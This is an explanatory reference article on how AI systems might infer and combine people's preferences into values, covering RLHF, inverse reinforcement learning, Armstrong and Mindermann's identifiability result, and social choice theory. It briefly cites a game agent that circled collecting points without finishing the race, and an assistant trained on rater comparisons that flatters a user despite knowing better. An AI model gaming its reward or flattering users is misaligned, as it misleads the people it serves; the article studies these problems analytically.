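# Turning many people's preferences into the values an AI acts on: how they could be combined and interpreted

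## What does it mean to turn people's preferences into an AI's values?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, splits the work into a technical part, how to encode values in a system so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values to encode. The subject of this reference involves both. People disagree with one another, and the same person may want different things at different times or in different settings, but an AI system needs some standard for choosing between possible actions. Turning people's preferences into such a standard is partly engineering, but it also draws on older disciplines. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the best-known training method, traces the method's origins to economics,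 philosophy and optimal control.

### Preferences, values and reference values

A preference is a person's ranking of particular options or choice between them, such as two answers to one question. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this a "thin" concept because a preference only puts options in order. Ranking one option above another may mean that the person is disposed to pick it, likes it more, or judges it better all things considered. These meanings conflict when someone picks an option that they would not, on reflection, call the better one.

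A value is a general consideration, such as honesty or kindness, that counts for or against many different acts. Values supply the reasons behind preferences. In the model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, a person first evaluates the options under each concept that matters to them, then weighs those evaluations against one another as far as they can, and decides. A record of the decision includes the ranking but not the reasons. Two people may rank the same answer first for unrelated reasons, so someone who knows only their rankings has little basis for predicting what either would think of a new answer.

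*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction but places goals between values and preferences. Values are the most general, people form goals from them in a given context, and preferences set priorities among options in light of both. "Value" also has an unrelated technical sense in machine learning, a numerical estimate of future reward. Lambert points out that authors writing about human feedback use both senses and do not always distinguish them. Here "value" always has the moral sense.

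Reference values are the standard by which an AI system compares possible actions. The term does not imply that the system cares about anything, or that the standard is a good one. Developers can write the standard by hand, but they tend to leave out something that matters. Gabriel describes an agent that was trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game and went round in circles collecting points without finishing the race. The alternative is value learning, which infers reference values from what people do, choose or say.

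### Three forms that reference values take

The oldest form is the utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. The system picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a good harvest counts for 10, a middling one for 4 and a failed one for 0, then a crop with even chances of a good harvest or a failure has an expected utility of 5, and the system would plant it rather than a crop certain to give a middling harvest.

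Representation theorems, the most famous of which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, justify using numbers in this way. They show that a utility function can represent any preferences that obey certain axioms of rationality, but people do not always obey them. One of the usual axioms, completeness, requires that a person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a materially secure one without political freedom. This person may find neither option better and yet not regard them as equally good, which a single number per option cannot represent.

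A reward model is trained on human comparisons to give each possible answer a numerical score. It does the job of a utility function over a narrower domain, the answers an assistant might give to a request, and nobody has to write the function down. Like a utility function, it produces a single number, so it merges different qualities of an answer, which may be accurate but unkind, or kind but evasive. Lambert describes this as compressing a reward landscape of many dimensions into a single scalar function, and regards it as the best that preference modelling can do.

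Constitutions and model specifications are documents in which developers write principles for how a system should behave. Unlike numbers, text can include reasons and exceptions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that free text doesn't specify what a value is or how values relate to one another, so everything depends on how a language model interprets the words. One failure it lists is an automated moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur. The paper promotes its own alternative, structured representations called thick models of value, but concedes that this is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. How consistently current systems act on written principles is an empirical question.

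### How training from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns comparisons into a reward model and the reward model into behaviour. In the recipe that the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) sets out, developers start from a language model that they have already trained on demonstrations of good answers. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. From many such judgements the developers fit a reward model, normally with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

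P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of x − score of y))

Equal scores thus give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The developers then train the language model to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 for Atari games and robotic agents, and Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to instruction-following language models in 2022.

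The comparisons carry limited information. Some developers ask people how strongly they prefer an answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, but in the cases Lambert describes, the reward model is trained only on which answer they preferred. People judge only which answer is better, and both may be wrong. Developers also use AI models to compare answers, and according to Lambert, the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest systems is unknown outside the companies. When the comparisons come from many people, fitting one score to all of them combines their preferences by some rule, whether or not anyone chose it.

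### How often preferences stand in for values

No step in this procedure refers to values, so describing the result as "aligned with human values" assumes that preferences between answers are an adequate substitute. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how common this assumption is. They began with four highly cited papers on alignment, including the ones by Christiano and by Ouyang, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, discarded papers that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two team members read each of the 94 against a list of 13 questions.

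Smart and colleagues count 79% of the papers as neither defining nor describing what they mean by values. Preferences stand in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% base values on principles. Utility maximisation is part of the technical framework in 87%, and 91% do not say whose values the system should follow. Smart and colleagues quote an exception, Ouyang and colleagues, who wrote that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values.

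The 82% is more reliable than the 79%. Smart and colleagues' readers agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper treats values as preferences or as principles, but 75.1% of the time on whether it defines values at all. The kappa for the second question was only 0.22, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The paper reports average agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen figures in its breakdown average nearer 70%.

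The sample is a larger problem because sorting by citations favours older papers. It includes nothing from 2025 or 2026, so the audit describes the literature that current methods grew out of, not necessarily current research. Three of the four starting papers also present training from human feedback, so papers that cite them are more likely than most to work with preferences.

McKinlay and colleagues also observed, across 172 papers, that authors use values, goals and preferences interchangeably as targets for alignment. They found the papers through a database search that ran to November 2023 and added others from bibliographies. They give no percentage and included only papers that attempt to define value alignment, so their review can't be used to check the 79%. It still offers some support, because they found the same habit in a sample built differently. Whether the habit does harm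 depends on what is lost when a ranking replaces the reasons behind it, which is easier to see in a single case.

### A running case and three separate tasks

A user has written a business plan and asks an AI assistant to judge it. The plan is weak. The assistant can reply in one of three ways:

- A: a blunt verdict that the plan is weak
- B: a softened verdict, with reasons
- C: encouragement only

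Suppose that 100 people read the three answers and rank them, without explaining why. 51 people rank A over B over C, and 49 rank B over C over A. To turn these rankings into something an assistant could act on, here and with other users, a developer must infer what each person values, combine those values across people, and interpret the result in each case.

**Inference.** The assistant must infer what the user herself wants, but Gabriel distinguishes six things that an AI system might align with, and they may favour different answers. Her instruction was to judge the plan. Her intention may have been to find out whether to put her savings into it. Her past behaviour may show that she rewards praise, which favours C. If she were rational and knew how weak the plan was, she might prefer A. Keeping her savings may be in her interest, whatever she would like to hear. The sixth target is what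 the assistant morally ought to tell her. Choosing among these targets requires a normative assumption, which is a premise about what counts as a mistake, whose preferences count or how to weigh them. Data on behaviour cannot supply that premise. Gabriel's general reason is that people could be mistaken, so studying what they do or believe does not establish what anyone ought to do.

The same uncertainty applies to the 100 rankings. Some of the 51 people who ranked A first may value honesty, and others may like short answers. Even if a developer knew exactly what each of the 100 people valued and why, she would still not know which answer the assistant should give, because 51 of them want one thing and 49 want another.

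**Combination.** To combine the preferences, the developer needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that takes many people's preferences or judgements and returns one collective result. She has to decide whether a majority of two should prevail over 49 people who ranked its favourite last. Facts about the 100 people can't settle this, however well she knows them, because the choice depends on a view about fairness or about how much a strong objection should weigh. A good rule also can't make up for poor inference. If the 49 ranked C over A because they mistook encouragement for kindness, even a perfectly fair procedure will pass on their mistake. The collective ranking of A, B and C applies only to this plan and this user, and does not by itself extend to a patient who asks about a test result.

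**Interpretation.** One could try to avoid that limit by combining values instead of rankings. Suppose all 100 people agree that the assistant should be honest and kind. Someone still has to interpret those values, which means working out what they require in a particular case. B seems to satisfy both, but a verdict can be softened until the reader no longer notices that it is negative, and people who share the two values may disagree about where that point lies. It may also be different for someone doing a school exercise than for someone about to mortgage a house. McKinlay and colleagues, who call this process contextualisation, give the example of a care robot that may need to act on different values with a patient than with a doctor or a relative, and may have to switch between them from moment to moment. They doubt that designers could ever list such contexts in advance. Interpreting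 values well also doesn't fix problems from the earlier steps. An assistant that applied "honest and kind" with perfect judgement would still be applying somebody's list, and if that list left out most of the people affected, good judgement would not make it more representative.

Training from human feedback combines people's preferences and extends them to new cases in a single process, which makes faults hard to trace. The reward model is fitted to the choices of many people at once, and it then scores responses to requests that none of them saw. If the finished assistant tells someone that their weak plan is wonderful, one cannot tell from the answer alone whether the raters enjoyed flattery, whether the fitting combined their choices badly, or whether the model carried over a pattern from other requests where encouragement was appropriate. Each of these faults has a different remedy,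 and collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not necessarily help with any of them.

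## Why can't an AI read people's values off their choices?

Economists and computer scientists already infer what people want from what they do, and this works in narrow tasks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two versions of the method, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. Both search for a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a numerical score, to explain people's choices. In the largest application Rawat and Rust know of, a team used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16–24%.

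Both versions assume that people try to maximise their reward, apart from random disturbances. This describes a driver choosing between two roads reasonably well, but it fits the user with the weak business plan less well, because that user may ask for honesty, punish it and then regret punishing it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) found that if nobody knows in advance how rational a person is, the person's behaviour alone does not rule out any reward function.

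### Two unknowns behind every choice

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two things. The reward function R contains what the person wants. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skill, haste, forgetfulness and bias. Together they produce a policy π, which is a complete list of what the person does in each situation:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only π, the person's behaviour, which depends on both their values and how they choose actions. Inferring the values from π is a little like being told that two numbers add up to ten and having to name the first. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that have not come up, so collecting more data on behaviour cannot help.

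Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. To see how bad this is, suppose that the user does two things. She asks the assistant for a frank verdict on her plan, and when the verdict arrives she replies angrily. Three strange pairs of planner and reward reproduce this exactly:

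- The planner always picks the action with the highest reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever she did in each situation and 0 for anything else. On this account she is perfectly rational and wanted to get angry.
- The planner always picks the action with the lowest reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever she did and 0 for anything else. She gets everything wrong.
- The planner returns her behaviour whatever the reward function is, and the reward is 0 for everything. She wants nothing.

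Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. An assistant that believed the first pair would help her get angry again. If it believed the second, it would try to stop her from doing whatever she was about to do. If it believed the third, it would have no reason to prefer one answer over another.

An AI that guesses wrong about a person's values can do much worse than it could have. Regret is the technical term for the gap between what the best course of action would have achieved and what the chosen one did. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever an AI does, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible. Every reward function fits the person's behaviour, so the AI can't rule that one out.

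Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, leaves a person's choices unchanged. This is harmless for one person but matters when comparing several people's rewards. Other ambiguities disappear when an observer watches a rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity between rewards and planner remains, because the planner could be flawed in every environment.

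### Why the simplest explanation is no help

Occam's razor, the usual rule of choosing the simplest explanation that fits, does not eliminate the degenerate pairs, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, and by this measure the degenerate pairs are very simple.

Applying the planner to the reward produces the person's behaviour, so any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate that behaviour. No such pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. A degenerate pair adds very little to that description, perhaps a line of code such as "return this behaviour, whatever the reward" or "score 1 if the action is on the list". The degenerate pairs are thus about as short as any pair can be.

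A sensible pair seems to need more detail, because it has to specify how far, and in which direction, the person goes wrong in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is anchoring, where an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes what they will pay for goods. A full account must name this bias and also specify how strong it is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies from person to person. People also disagree about which acts are irrational, so any particular account includes judgements that the behaviour doesn't determine.

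Only part of this argument is proven. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as possible, provided the programming language is reasonable. (Someone could rig a language so that the sensible pair is a single character.) They only conjecture that sensible pairs are longer, and support this partly by pointing out that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for centuries without success. That is suggestive, but a short rule might still exist.

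The conclusion doesn't depend much on the conjecture. If the sensible pair turned out to be as short as the degenerate ones, they would tie on simplicity. A second proof applies however long the sensible pair is. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only two minus signs to the description. For example, the account that the user values frankness and sometimes loses her temper is about as short as the account that she hates frankness and is systematically bad at avoiding it, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either.

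### One angry reply, three readings

Several plausible interpretations also fit what the user did, so the problem isn't just a mathematical artefact of the degenerate pairs, which nobody would believe.

| Reading | What she wants | Where the mistake is | What the assistant should do next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lapse of temper | A frank verdict | In the angry reply | Be frank again |
| A polite fiction | Praise | Nowhere: she asked for frankness because people are supposed to | Encourage her |
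| A change of mind | Frankness when she asked, comfort now | Nowhere: her wishes changed | Soften the verdict, or ask her again |

If the same thing happened ten more times, she might still have a bad temper, be keeping up a polite fiction each time, or want frankness only until she gets it. An apology the next morning would seem to favour the lapse of temper, but it could also be a polite fiction or another change of mind. Most people would find one of these readings more plausible than the others, and they might be right. But they would be relying on a view about when people mean what they say, which is not in the record of her behaviour.

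Armstrong and Mindermann give a neater example from poker. Alice has a hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. He is unlikely to hold it, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. If she wants money, she called because she worked out the odds from the cards and expects to win. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, she called because she judged his hand from his manner and expects to lose. The same call is therefore consistent with two exactly opposite rewards, depending on how she judged his hand.

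Looking inside Alice's head would help here, since one procedure uses the cards and the other uses Bob's behaviour, but only if the observer knew which of her internal states stood for the cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that anyone who knew a human Alice could usually tell from her behaviour on other occasions, but they add that people who read one another this way are already making a great many assumptions.

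### What a normative assumption does

A normative assumption is a claim about what counts as a mistake, and it lets us choose between readings. One could treat regret as evidence of error. If the user says the next day that she wishes she hadn't snapped, then the angry reply was the mistake and the assistant should stay frank. This assumption fails for someone who regrets asking only because the truth was unwelcome. One could instead trust considered statements over impulses, which favours her written request over her outburst. But people try hardest to sound respectable when they choose their words carefully, so this approach takes for granted that her request wasn't a polite fiction. Or one could assume a particular bias, for example that people react to bad news more strongly in the first few minutes than they would later endorse, and discount early anger by a fixed amount.

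Psychology can only partly answer these questions. Researchers can measure how quickly anger fades, but no experiment can show that the calm person's opinion is the one that should count. Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

Current methods contain normative assumptions as well, usually unstated. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that the probability of a choice c rises exponentially with its expected utility:

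P(c) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of c)

The constant β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and β equal to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model that developers use to fit reward models. Suppose a rater, annoyed by bluntness, picks softened answers over blunt ones in 8 of 10 comparisons. The model scores the softened answers ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points, higher. It accounts only for random mistakes, so if annoyance consistently pushes the rater toward softened answers, the model records that as a preference for them.

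Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to Boltzmann rationality because people's departures from rationality are often systematic. If known biases are written into the model as a list, the result depends on the list being complete. Learning the biases and preferences together from data is subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest limiting the kinds of mistakes to expect by assuming resource rationality, which means that people make good use of limited time and attention. Armstrong and Mindermann doubted one form of this idea, which explains biases as sensible responses to an ancestral environment. They thought it extremely hard to carry out and objected that it equates people's goals with evolution's. A version that refers only to people's current limits would avoid the second objection, though probably not the first.

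Another option, proposed in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), is to collect people's behaviour on tasks with known rewards and train a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour. This can capture biases that nobody has named. But someone still has to say what people wanted in the training tasks, and the model works on other tasks only if people make similar mistakes there. For example, a developer could learn a lot about people's mistakes by paying them to find the weakest of five plans, but this might not show what mistakes they make with their own plans.

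### What stays open when the assumptions are right

Even a correct planner doesn't settle everything. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) takes a person who chooses better actions more often than worse ones according to a known formula, and asks what unlimited data on their behaviour would reveal. The data cannot distinguish a reward function from any other that results from adding

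Φ(s) − β × expected Φ(s′)

Here s is the present situation, s′ is the next one, β is now the rate at which the person discounts the future, and Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each situation. The added term acts as a bonus that is subtracted again at the next step. Over a whole course of action the bonuses cancel, except for the one attached to the starting point, which is the same whatever the person does. So an AI can't tell from the user's choices whether she values revising her plan for its own sake or for the savings it is likely to protect. The two explanations would predict different choices only if circumstances changed and revising no longer protected her savings.

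Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, tested a similar question by simulation. They used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer demands part of a sum of money, here 1,000 units, and a responder accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. Each simulated proposer had two hidden numbers: how much it valued wealth over fairness, and how much weight it gave to its own values as against the norm. The norm was the midpoint between the lowest demand it had seen rejected and the highest it had seen accepted. The proposer's demand was a weighted average:

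demand = w × (demand its values favour) + (1 − w) × (demand the norm favours)

The observer knew this formula and only had to find the two numbers, so it checked all 19,392 combinations on a fine grid. With fewer than four rounds of play, an average of 69.2 combinations fitted equally well. After ten rounds, the observer found a unique answer in only 57.4% of cases.

Suppose the norm favours 500 and the proposer demands 600. The proposer's values may favour 700 with a weight of one half, or 600 with a weight of 1. If later replies move the norm to 600, the first proposer will demand 650 and the second will still demand 600, so the observer can tell them apart. The observer can also cause such changes. When it took the responder's role and chose its replies to widen the range of norms, the share of unique answers rose to 86.7%, after 8.2 extra rounds on average. Asking hypothetical questions,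 such as what the proposer would demand next if an accepted offer had been rejected, gave a share of 83.5% after only 1.8 extra rounds on average.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that ignoring the remaining ambiguity could lead to great regret. Their results seem to support a milder warning, because the rival estimates were close together after ten rounds. The standard deviation was about 0.02 for the first number, which ranged over nearly 2, and under 0.01 for the second, which ran from 0 to 1. The simulation still shows that an observer with the correct formula and only two values to consider may not find a single answer. But it was an easy case with no real people, and the researchers list the assumption that values are stable among its limitations.

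Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a more serious result about biased perception. Their simulated user repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which succeeds at some unknown rate, and learns from the results. A biased user misperceives some of the results. If an assistant's advice helps half the time, and the user notices every success but mistakes 40% of the failures for successes, the advice will seem to help 70% of the time (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7). She will then choose exactly as an unbiased user would if the advice really helped 70% of the time, so no amount of data on her choices can distinguish the two cases. In simulations of up to 800 rounds, classifiers given only the choices were right half the time, no better than guessing. An observer who also saw the true results could tell the users apart.

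Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect confirmation bias by intervening. A user with this bias discounts failures more heavily the more confident she already is. The observer makes an option fail several times in a row, and a biased user keeps choosing it after an unbiased one would have given up. This distinguished the two kinds of user almost completely within 16 rounds when the observer could force the choice of option, and within 27 when it could not. It is still an open question whether an observer could ever detect confirmation bias by watching alone.

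The same test can miss a fixed bias that makes a user ignore some successes but never misread a failure. Biechy and colleagues also say that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away and that nobody should give users fabricated outcomes. The test only compares hypotheses that the researchers supplied, so a user who stuck with failing advice out of loyalty would look biased. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes a different assumption, that a person's way of choosing stays fixed while the observer watches. All this work still relies on assumptions, though weaker or more realistic ones.

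### Armstrong's proposal for one person

Armstrong later proposed a method that states its assumptions openly. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast episode about the proposal, describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people build in the assumptions and the AI does most of the inferring. The method starts from what Armstrong calls partial preferences, which are comparisons in a person's mental models between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. Short hypothetical questions would bring these preferences out, ideally without putting the person in an unusual state of mind.

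The AI would then group similar partial preferences, extend them to new situations, weight each by its strength, and add them up. Preferences about preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, would raise or lower the weights of the others. The result would be a utility function for one person at one time.

Suppose the user gives honesty a weight of 3 and encouragement a weight of 4. Answer A is blunt, with full honesty and no encouragement, so it scores 3. Answer B is softened, with 70% of the honesty and 60% of the encouragement, so it scores 4.5. Answer C offers only encouragement and scores 4, so B wins. But the user also wishes she could take criticism better. If this wish raises the weight on honesty to 5 and lowers the weight on encouragement to 2, A scores 5, B scores 4.7 and C scores 2, so she should get the blunt answer. If it moves each weight by only one point, B still wins,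 with 4.6 against 4 for A.

The user's behaviour doesn't determine how far the weights should move, so the method has to stipulate it. It also stipulates that preferences are located in mental models, that their strengths can be added, and that answers about extreme situations count for less. A separate rule covers mistaken beliefs. If someone wants to date a person because they expect it to make them happy and respected, the method records happiness and respect as the preferences, and would steer them away from the relationship if it would bring neither. Armstrong accepts that locating preferences in mental models is a normative assumption, and he says the method synthesises the utility function rather than discovering it.

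The proposal avoids the 2017 result because it uses what happens inside a person as well as what they do. But someone then has to work out which brain states represent being rich or being honest, which is the difficulty from the poker game on a much larger scale. Extending partial preferences is also hard. A person who values conscious happiness, for example, may not know which physical systems are conscious. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applied the procedure to a simple artificial agent with contradictory preferences, which suggested to him that there may be a cleaner way to combine them. The exercise helps make the procedure concrete, but it isn't evidence that the procedure would work on a person.

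### Do shared expectations solve the problem?

People work out what others want every day and often agree about it, so the argument above would be wrong if it implied that they couldn't. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people must share normative assumptions, which they bring to their observations rather than learn from them.

A language model may have picked up the same assumptions from human text. Text records people's choices, but it also includes novels, advice columns and apologies in which people explain what someone really meant, or say that he was tired and not himself. A model that has learned from these could probably predict that many readers would put the user's anger down to temper. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because developers who rely on such a prediction are assuming that ordinary human judgements about error are roughly right. That assumption is plausible,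 and it makes the result much less discouraging than it first appears, because nobody has to write a theory of human irrationality from scratch if a model can learn a workable one from text.

How far this goes depends partly on how similarly people interpret behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite experiments on a well-known puzzle about risk, where participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. In a community where people ask for frankness out of politeness, readers might well assume the user doesn't mean her request. A model that has learned this community's expectations and another's still needs a basis for choosing which to apply to her. People also tend to overlook their own biases, and a model that learned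 from their judgements could overlook the same ones.

An assistant may also correctly predict how people would read the user's anger but not act on that prediction. If its developers trained it on comparisons between answers, it has learned to produce the answers raters pick. It may be able to explain that she was only being touchy and still flatter her.

There is little direct evidence. When Biechy and colleagues used a language model as the observer, it detected biased users with the help of interventions. At its best, it gave the biased user the higher score in 92% of pairs made up of one biased and one unbiased user. It was less accurate when it had to say whether a single user was biased, which suggests that it ranked users well but set the threshold for bias in the wrong place. Biechy and colleagues also report that language models showed limitations resembling the bias they were looking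 for. Their language-model experiments used Qwen3-4B, which is far smaller than today's leading assistants, so larger models may do better. The researchers had already defined the bias that the model had to spot, so the experiment did not test whether a model would agree with people about what counts as a bias.

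## How can different people's preferences be put on one scale?

Once developers have worked out what each person wants, using some assumptions about error, they need to combine many sets of preferences into one standard for the assistant. Social choice theory, which dates from around the time of the French Revolution, is the study of how to do this. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that developers have to decide whose views to include, how to identify them, and how to combine them.

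Baum was responding to proposals that an AI should take its ethics from society so that its designers don't have to impose their own. He argues that designers can't leave the three decisions to the system, because how it decides will depend on how they set it up. Elections have the same difficulty, since somebody must already have the vote to decide who gets it. In the United States, for example, women gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

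### Who counts, and how to measure what they want

The 100 readers who ranked the three answers to the business plan don't include the user herself, and they may not include anyone who depends on her savings. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. The passengers benefit from going faster, but everyone else bears more of the pollution. He cites a study in which the car's energy efficiency varied by 13% depending on how it was programmed.

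Deciding whose preferences to count gets harder as more groups are considered. About a quarter of people are under 15, and elections routinely exclude them. Future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive today, and animals have interests but can't answer a survey. If AI systems ever deserved a say, someone could copy one until its copies outvoted everyone else. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum adds that people could steer the result by changing who makes up society, through fertility policy or even genocide.

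Even after developers have decided whose views to include, the results can vary widely depending on how they measure those views. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much less people value gains and losses that come later. The estimated yearly discount rates ran from −6%, which makes the future more valuable than the present, to infinity, which makes it worthless. Some of the variation came from what was at stake, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to the measurement procedures. He also gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast but thinks people ought to drive in a way that saves energy. A car designed to follow her preferences would speed if those preferences were inferred from her driving, but would save energy if they were taken from her views on how people ought to drive.

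Developers could instead try to measure what people would want after careful reflection. Baum doubts that reflection reliably gives better results, and cites the philosopher David Benatar, whose reasoning led him to conclude that people should stop having children. Developers would also have to decide how long people should reflect and whether they should do it alone or together.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, are more optimistic about collective control. They count everyone affected by a system as a stakeholder and propose deciding each group's weight democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advice. Someone would still have to choose the council's members and voting rule, so Baum's problem would arise again there. But the public could see and contest a council's decision more easily than one that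 developers made without announcing it. Baum accepts that social choice can reduce how far designers impose their own views.

### Why rankings can fail to give an answer

Suppose only three people rank the answers to the business plan, where A is blunt, B is softened, and C offers only encouragement. The first person ranks A over B over C, the second ranks B over C over A, and the third ranks C over A over B. The third person likes encouragement best but prefers a blunt answer to a softened one.

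Suppose three people vote on answers A, B and C, two at a time, and A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No answer beats both of the others, so the result depends on the order of the votes. If they vote on A and B first and then put the winner against C, C wins. If they start with B and C, A wins. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the result.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions, which in plain words are:

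- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always returns a collective ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.
- The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

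Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite group of two or more people. Majority voting breaks the second condition because some sets of rankings produce a cycle. Other rules meet that condition but break a different one. The Borda rule, which matters for current training methods, breaks the last.

Not every disagreement produces a cycle. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting gives a consistent ranking if the options lie along a line, everyone likes options less the further they are from a favourite point, and the number of voters is odd. The three answers lie along a line from blunt to soft, but the reader who ranks C over A over B doesn't fit the pattern, because they like both ends better than the middle. Cycles are a greater risk when people are dividing something up. If three people vote on how to share a cake,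 and each wants only a bigger slice, two of them can always outvote the third to take some of the third's share.

The 100 readers in the running case don't produce a cycle either. Fifty-one of them have the same ranking, so the majority ranks A over B over C. The difficulty here is that the other 49 put A last, and their rankings don't show whether they find it slightly or much worse than B.

### What comparable utilities add

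Suppose that each reader also rates the answers from 0, for the worst reply they can imagine, to 1, for the best, and that the numbers mean the same for everyone. Here are two ways the ratings could turn out:

| | A: blunt | B: softened | C: encouragement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Profile 1:** the 51 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Profile 1:** the 49 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.949 | 0.245 |
| **Profile 2:** the 51 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
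| **Profile 2:** the 49 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.902 | 0.541 | 0.441 |

Each reader's ranking of the answers is the same in both profiles, but B has the higher average in Profile 1 and A has the higher average in Profile 2. In Profile 1, the 51 would lose very little by getting B, and the 49 would lose a lot by getting A. In Profile 2, the 51 have much more at stake. A rule that uses only rankings must choose the same answer in both profiles, so if the average is the right standard, the rule is wrong in at least one of them.

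Arrow had excluded this kind of information because, like many economists of his time, he thought that comparing one person's utility with another's was meaningless. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) explains that Arrow's impossibility result depends on this exclusion. Sen had proved in 1970 that the result still holds when people report how strongly they feel, if those strengths cannot be compared between people.

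Profile 2 shows why. If nothing connects one person's unit of utility to another's, multiplying the 49 people's ratings by five doesn't change anything the ratings are meant to represent. But it changes the averages to 2.47 for A and 2.501 for B, so B now wins. A rule that must give the same result before and after the multiplication therefore can't simply average the ratings.

Even limited comparisons between people are enough to avoid Arrow's result. One could compare only who is worse off, not by how much, and choose the answer whose worst-off reader does best. In Profile 1, the worst-off readers get 0 under A, 0.9 under B and 0 under C, so this rule chooses B. In Profile 2, they get 0.8, 0.1 and 0, so it chooses A.

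Grades such as "good" and "poor" can also avoid Arrow's result, for example by ranking options by their median grade, but only if people use the grades in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if one person's "good" is another's "acceptable", the grades may carry no more information than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's then applies.

Even rough comparisons between people can be useful. In Sen's example, Nero surely gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost in total, although nobody can put everyone's feelings on a precise common scale. In Profile 2, A has the higher average unless one unit of utility for the 49 is worth more than about 4.7 units for the 51. In Profile 1, B has the higher average unless one unit for the 51 is worth more than about 9.6 units for the 49. A developer who was confident that the true ratio was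 well within those limits could choose between A and B without knowing the exact ratio.

Sen also questions whether satisfaction is the right thing to compare. People living in long-term poverty or under an oppressive government may learn to want only what they can get, and take pleasure in small improvements. Their satisfaction then understates how badly off they are. Sen prefers to compare what people are able to do and be, which he calls their capabilities. An AI system that compared capabilities would use a different standard from one that compared ratings, even if both used the same formula to combine the results across people.

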